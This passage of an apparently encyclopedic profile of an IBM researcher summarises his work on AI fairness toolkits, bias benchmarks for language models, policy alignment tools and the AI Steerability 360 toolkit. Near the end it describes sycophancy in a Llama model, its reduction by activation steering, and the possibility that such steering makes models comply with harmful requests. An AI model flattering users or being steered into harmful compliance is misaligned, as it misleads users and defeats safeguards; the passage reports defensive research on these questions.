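- **Distributional robustness**, meaning how well a model holds up on a different population. For example, they trained a model to predict who has a bank account, using data on people in Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania, and tested it on people in Uganda.
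- **Adversarial robustness**, meaning how much an attacker has to change a person's data to change the decision.

The datasets ranged from 303 heart patients to 1.1 million US mortgage applications. No type of model did best on everything.

| Model | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Highest accuracy on seven of eight datasets; hard to attack; accuracy held up on new populations | Among the worst for balanced accuracy; explanations often unreliable |
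| Random forest | Good on most measures, especially with small datasets; hard to attack | Gained least from reweighing |
| Logistic regression | Most reliable explanations; often good balanced accuracy | Lower accuracy; easier to attack |
| Neural network | Fairly good balanced accuracy on large datasets | Lower accuracy; least reliable explanations; often the easiest to attack |

Reweighing made models fairer on every dataset. Gradient boosting and random forests lost little accuracy, but neural networks often lost more. Reweighing also tended to make models easier to attack, sometimes much easier. On new populations, accuracy dropped by 10 to 15% for some models and datasets, and fairness also got much worse.

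The census data show why fairness may not carry over from one population to another. Among people born in the United States, 26.9% of white people and 13.9% of non-white people had high incomes. Among those born elsewhere, the figures were 17.4% and 23%. A correction that favours non-white people would narrow the gap among people born in the United States but widen it among those born elsewhere.

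On the mortgage data, logistic regression had a fairness ratio of 0.25 and gradient boosting a nearly perfect 0.95, but gradient boosting may have scored well by approving almost every application. Its high accuracy and poor balanced accuracy suggest this, since lenders had approved about 94% of the applications. A model that approved everyone would have a ratio of exactly 1 but be useless to a lender.

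The ratio also makes sense as a measure of fairness only when a positive prediction is a benefit. In the heart dataset, a positive prediction means heart disease, which 60% of the older patients and 30% of the younger ones had. Predicting it at equal rates in both groups would mean missing disease in older people or wrongly diagnosing it in younger ones.

Singh and colleagues used a single measure for most of the properties, and only 20 records per run to test resistance to attack. Their printed formula for balanced accuracy averages the shares of positive and negative predictions that are correct, whereas the standard formula averages the shares of actual positives and negatives that the model identifies. If they used the printed formula in their experiments, their balanced accuracy figures are not comparable with those of most other studies. They planned an extended version with more measures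 and models, but dblp listed none under a similar title by July 2024.

### How the toolkit fared in practice

The AIF360 team's first mock-ups for a web demonstration asked visitors to choose a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one of up to five measures. This overwhelmed even people who knew AI, so the team cut the number of choices.

They also acknowledged that the toolkit covers only part of fairness. It measures who gets which benefits and leaves out questions such as how to compensate people for harm. IBM's own guidance limits the toolkit to allocation and risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022).

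Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners try AIF360 and Microsoft's similar toolkit, Fairlearn, for the first time. All 11 had dealt with fairness problems at work. They thought aloud as they worked on predicting which Portuguese school pupils needed extra tutoring.

Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring sensitive columns. This often fails because other columns can reveal the same information. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. Most then copied code from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason about what the choice of fairness measure or sensitive attribute would imply.

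Participants liked AIF360's breadth and its references to research, but found some of its terms confusing. Several wanted charts they could show managers. Many also remarked that Fairlearn closely resembled scikit-learn, the machine-learning library they already used. AIF360 also followed scikit-learn's conventions, but apparently less visibly.

Tutoring is an allocation problem, and the data recorded pupils' sex, so the task fell within IBM's stated limits for AIF360. The participants still had trouble with it. There were few of them, and some of their mistakes might disappear with practice, because they had only about half an hour to explore both toolkits. But time is short at work too. In a survey that accompanied the study, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem, and only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process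 for handling one. Manish Nagireddy, who co-wrote the study, was publishing with Singh by 2023.

Many fairness tools do not last long enough for their developers to fix such problems. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, examined 61 projects and classified about a third as active. More than half had become inactive within three years. AIF360 was one of the most popular, with 838 forks (copies made by other developers), compared with 418 for Fairlearn. Varshney's CV lists two honors for AIF360: a runner-up place in a Harvard technology competition in 2020 and an award from the Falling Walls Science Summit in 2022.

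AIF360 has since moved out of IBM's sole control. LF AI (2020), a foundation for open-source AI projects, announced that it was taking on three "Trusted AI" toolkits, and AIF360's code is now in an account that hosts the foundation's projects. People still use the toolkit, but development has almost stopped. In 2025 Ecosyste.ms recorded about 21,600 downloads in a month, some of them probably automated, but only two commits in the previous year. In early 2025, the latest release listed on RepositoryStats was from April 8, 2024.

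## Aligning and testing language models, and Singh's current role

In 2018, the year IBM released AIF360, Singh also worked on teaching software agents to follow rules they weren't explicitly given. His collaborators included Francesca Rossi, then at IBM on leave from the University of Padova. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) tested their method on the video game Pac-Man, where the player earns points by eating dots and, for short periods, ghosts. They forbade eating ghosts, but the agent had to learn this rule from examples of play.

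The agent has two policies, or strategies for choosing moves. One learns by trial and error to score as many points as it can. The other learns from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. From 100 demonstrations it inferred a heavy penalty for eating ghosts. A third component, the orchestrator, looks at the state of the game at each step and puts one policy in control. It learns to maximise

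λ × (value under the learned rules) + (1 − λ) × (value in game points)

where each value includes both the immediate reward and the future rewards that the move makes likely. The user sets λ between 0, which ignores the rules, and 1, which ignores the score.

On its own, the points policy averaged 1,676 points a game, while the rule-following policy averaged 1,269 and ate almost no ghosts. When the two were mixed, the agent's behavior changed abruptly with λ. It ate many ghosts at 0.215 or below and almost none above 0.22. At moderate settings it played for points until the ghosts became edible, then switched to the rule-following policy until they were dangerous again. The researchers kept the two policies separate instead of merging their rewards so that an observer could see which one was in control at any moment.

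The test was fairly easy. The demonstrations came from a program that already followed the rule, with 3% random moves to imitate human mistakes. The researchers also gave the learner only four features of the game, one of which was the number of ghosts eaten. Without such a short list, an agent would first have to work out what the rule was about.

### Bias in language models

From 2021 Singh's fairness research extended to language models. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied models that identify toxic comments so that websites can moderate them. A model that flags harmless comments because they mention Islam, for example, can push Muslims out of a discussion. The team trained 14 language models for this task, with 12 million to 400 million parameters, on two collections of online comments.

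They measured fairness by equalised odds, comparing comments that mention a topic such as religion with comments that don't. The score is the larger of two gaps between these groups, one in the share of toxic comments caught and the other in the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged, and a perfect score is 0. If a model catches toxic comments equally well in both groups but wrongly flags 15% of harmless comments that mention religion and 5% of other harmless comments, its score is 0.10.

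Baldini and colleagues found a weak tendency for larger models to be less unfair, whereas some researchers had argued that larger models would be more biased because they absorb more from uncurated text. The correlation between size and unfairness was −0.36 on one dataset and −0.19 on the other, so size accounted for only about 13% and 4% of the variation. The models also differed in design and training data, so even this small effect may not come from size.

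Chance had a surprisingly large effect on fairness. Training starts from a random seed, an arbitrary number that affects the model's initial weights and the order of its data. Changing only the seed moved one large model's unfairness score between 0.11 and 0.30, while its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. A developer who picks a model by accuracy could therefore end up with a score at either end of the unfairness range.

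The team also tried two methods of correcting the models' outputs after training, both designed for tables of data. It used AIF360's code for one. The other lowered the score for comments about religion from 0.18 to 0.08 in the BERT model, but left the score for comments about LGBT people at 0.15. These corrections take seconds or minutes on a laptop. They address only what a comment mentions; the data did not record who wrote it.

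Unlike a classifier, which only labels text, a chatbot can give biased advice. *SocialStigmaQA* (Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues, 2023) tests for this using 93 stigmas in American society, such as having facial scars, living in a trailer park or choosing not to have children. Its 37 question templates describe everyday situations. In one, the user has interviewed a job candidate who has one of the stigmas and asks whether to hire them. The best answer is "can't tell", because the user hasn't given enough information.

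Each combination of template and stigma has three versions: a plain one, one that praises the person, and one in which the user expresses doubt. With 37 control questions that mention no stigma, this makes 10,360 prompts. Two open models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, gave biased answers to between 45% and 59% of the prompts, depending on the model and how it generated text.

These totals are hard to interpret without the control questions, because a model may tend to give the same answer whatever the question. The table shows how often Flan-T5 gave the biased answer to the plain version when it always chose the most probable next word.

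| Type of question | No stigma mentioned | Stigma mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| "No" is biased, as in "Should I hire them?" | 22% | 84% |
| "Yes" is biased, as in "Shall I refuse to treat them?" | 0% | 7% |

Mentioning a stigma had a very large effect on answers to the first type of question. The model answered "no" to 93% of the second type even when no stigma was mentioned, so the low figures for those questions are less reassuring than they seem.

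When the team asked Flan-T5 to reason step by step, its biased "no" answers fell from 69% to 54% across all versions of the questions, but its biased "yes" answers rose from 5% to 42%. Much of that rise probably had little to do with stigma, because "yes" answers to the matching control questions also rose, from 0% to 36%. The team had also switched to sampling words randomly for these runs, so the reasoning may not have caused the whole change.

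The researchers read 600 of the step-by-step answers and concluded that they should not count as explanations. In one, the model reasoned that the doctor did not treat fundamentalist Christians, then answered "no" when asked whether to refuse treatment.

Bias was strongest for stigmas about sex and drugs, and weaker for race and gender. But the list includes sex offenders and drug dealers, and some caution towards them is reasonable. Nagireddy and colleagues acknowledge that hiring certain drug users may be illegal and that parents may have their own views about whose house their children visit. So the overall bias rate includes some answers that many people would defend.

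### Adapting a model to an organisation's rules

Companies that provide language models usually train them to avoid widely recognised harms, but the organisations that use the models often have other requirements. A bank may not want its chatbot to mention competitors' products, and a medical application shouldn't treat the names of body parts as profanity. *Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of tools for adapting a model to rules like these. The paper's example is a chatbot that answers IBM employees' general questions while following the company's Business Conduct Guidelines, a 46-page document with 306 policies.

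Training a model on the document would teach it the vocabulary but not how to apply the policies. A component called Framers therefore turns the document into examples. It takes questions, answers and summaries from the guidelines, and other language models write many more in the same style. This produced 100,000 examples. After the team removed faulty ones and set some aside for testing, about 76,000 remained for training.

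People also write short scenarios that follow a policy, break it or are ambiguous. In one, an employee politely declines to tell a friend about a confidential deal. Language models then generate similar scenarios for every policy. A knowledge graph, which stores concepts and the relations between them, supplies background missing from the guidelines, such as what counts as a competitor.

The Instructors component trains the model on this material. Where rules conflict, it can score an answer against each rule separately and weight the scores by importance. The Auditors component then tests the result, partly by having people put the same questions to the adapted model and the original. If only the adapted model follows the policy, the training helped. If the original gives better answers, poor data or conflicting values may have made the adapted model worse. If both fail, the model needs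 more or better examples.

For the demonstration, the team adapted IBM's Granite model and let both the original and adapted versions look up relevant passages. This makes the comparison fairer, because otherwise the adapted model could perform better just because it had been exposed to the guidelines.

Achintalwar and colleagues argue that such tools shift power from model providers to the communities that use the models. But the organisation that deploys a model and the people who talk to it may want different things. One of the paper's examples is China's requirement that generated content reflect "core socialist values". The researchers say they may not agree with every use they list, but should not impose their personal values on others.

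Organisations also need to choose between models, often without correct answers to test them against. In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) had models judge each other in groups of three to find the weakest. Repeating this produced rankings close to the true ones on summarisation, multiple-choice and dialogue tasks.

### Testing whether models apply categories consistently

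A model that applies rules must determine which cases they cover. For example, a rule for all surgeons also applies to cardiac surgeons, because a cardiac surgeon is a kind of surgeon. BenInq, the insurance system from the 1990s, reached such conclusions by following links in a network. A language model has no explicit network of this kind, and its answer can change with the wording of the question.

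In *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) gave nine models ten invented workplace policies, such as one that lets only paediatric surgeons operate on patients under 18. They asked 14 questions about how each policy applied to different specialists. Every model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on at least four policies, and two did so on all ten. The most consistent model, a version of Mixtral, got 19 of 140 answers wrong. The models answered direct questions about the categories more consistently when facts from a knowledge graph were added to the prompt.

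Three of the same authors, including Singh, joined Rosario Uceda-Sosa again for a much larger test a year later. Uceda-Sosa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, generate the questions in four main steps:

1. Choose a broad concept such as medical occupations, one property, and 10 to 20 specific concepts. Extract the links between them from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that volunteers edit.
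2. Work out which other links must follow. If a paediatric surgeon is a kind of surgeon, and a surgeon is a kind of medical specialist, then a paediatric surgeon is a kind of medical specialist. Add some false links as well.
3. Ask language models for several ways to phrase each question, and keep those that the models agree are equivalent. This has to happen separately for each subject, because "Is every orthopedic surgeon a surgeon?" makes sense but "Is every algebra a mathematics?" does not.
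4. Put the questions into clusters in which every answer should be "yes" or every answer should be "no". Most clusters contain four versions of one question. Others test a chain of links or whether a property carries over to a narrower concept.

The resulting benchmark has more than 6,000 clusters and 30,000 questions in eight subjects, from household appliances to natural disasters. A model is inconsistent on a cluster if it mixes "yes" and "no". If its answers all agree but contradict Wikidata, the researchers record a consistent disagreement, since Wikidata may be wrong.

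They tested 11 models from the DeepSeek, Llama, Granite and Mistral families. The paper reports inconsistency in about 10% of clusters in its results section, but 7% to 10% in its conclusion. Consistent disagreements made up about 2%, and in most of these the model denied a link that Wikidata contains. Larger and newer models were not much more consistent. All 11 models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show how later models would do.

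One odd answer is enough to make a cluster inconsistent, so with four questions in each cluster, the inconsistency rate could be 10% when only 2.5% of answers are out of line. A model is also more likely to give at least one odd answer in a longer cluster. Music genres, where the models did unusually badly, had the longest clusters, averaging 6.1 questions, compared with 4.5 for software, where they did better. Some of the difference between subjects may therefore come from the design of the test.

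Some of the trouble with music probably came from Wikidata itself. Many of the disputed links involved English folk and country music, and contributors use "country music" to mean different things. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find parts of a knowledge graph that a person should check.

The tests also assume that whatever is true of a category is true of everything in it, so passing them would not show that a model can handle rules with exceptions, like those in BenInq. The researchers mention other limits. People choose the subjects and properties by hand, and language models write the rewordings, which may be less reliable in specialised fields. The models tested also always chose the most probable next word, and other ways of generating text might give different results.

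### AI Steerability 360

Once a test reveals a problem, a developer can try many methods of changing the model's behaviour, but these often come with incompatible software. AIF360 addressed a similar difficulty with fairness methods. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which has 13 authors including Singh, presents an open-source Python toolkit that addresses it for steering methods, which give deliberate, lightweight control of a language model's behaviour. The toolkit sorts these methods by where they intervene.

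| Point of intervention | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt | Adding worked examples |
| Structure | The model's weights or architecture | Further training |
| State | Internal activity while the model runs | Shifting its activations |
| Output | How the model chooses its words | Searching for continuations that score well |

State methods leave the weights alone, so their effect ends when the user switches them off. The paper demonstrates one on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The developer supplies prompts with two replies each, one sycophantic and one not. The toolkit records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at one layer for both replies. It averages the differences to get a direction, v, that represents sycophancy. As the model writes its answer, the toolkit changes the activations at that layer:

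new activation = old activation + m × v

A negative m pushes the model away from sycophancy. Miehling and colleagues set m to −10 at layer 15 of a small Llama 2 model. In their example, a user introduces herself as a renowned researcher, states a strong opinion and asks whether the model agrees with a related claim. The original model agreed. The steered model replied that it had no personal opinions and that experts had not reached a consensus. Miehling and colleagues call the steered reply more balanced, but the printed text also avoids choosing either of the two answers offered, so the steering may have made the model evasive as well as less sycophantic.

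Developers can put one or more methods into a "steering pipeline" and run several pipelines on the same task with the same measures. They can also vary a method's strength, as the paper does with PASTA, a state method that makes a model pay more attention to chosen parts of the prompt, in this case the instructions. The test used a small Qwen model and instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 500 words without commas. Another model scored the quality of the replies.

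The model followed instructions best at strengths of around 10 to 15, within a tested range of 5 to 30. At higher strengths, it followed instructions less well and the quality of its replies also fell. Someone who tested only one high strength could wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work, and someone who measured only how well the model followed instructions would miss the drop in quality.

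The team also tested the truthfulness of a model using PASTA together with DeAL, an output method that looks ahead at possible continuations. A model can avoid false statements by saying very little, so they also measured how informative the answers were. The combination could balance truthfulness and informativeness better than either method alone. They suspect this is because PASTA gives DeAL better candidates to choose from. Singh had worked on a related question in a 2023 paper with Nagireddy and others about combining methods for trustworthy machine learning.

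Miehling and colleagues state several limits of the toolkit. It relies on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which gives access to a model's internals but runs much more slowly than software built for speed. This can make it impractical to use large benchmarks to check whether steering has damaged a model's general abilities. Finding the best settings is also difficult, and the toolkit does not yet automate it. Steering may also have side effects that the user did not think to measure.

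The same controls could make a model comply with harmful requests. The authors reply that people already exploit such techniques, and that understanding them better helps reduce the risks. They also say it remains unclear who should decide what a model is steered towards.

### Current role

Singh was still at IBM as of 2026. The AI Steerability 360 paper, which the ACL Anthology lists in that year's proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists IBM Research as every author's affiliation but gives no job titles. The most recent dated source for Singh's title is the United Nations Development Programme blog post of January 11, 2018, which gives it as research staff member. The title may have changed since.

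In the 2018 post, which they signed jointly, Singh, Kapto and Iyer also gave their shared view of AI's effects on society. They wrote that AI is neither good nor bad in itself and that what matters is how people use it. They were mostly optimistic, and said that their system for searching national development plans could cut an assessment from three or four weeks to three or four days.
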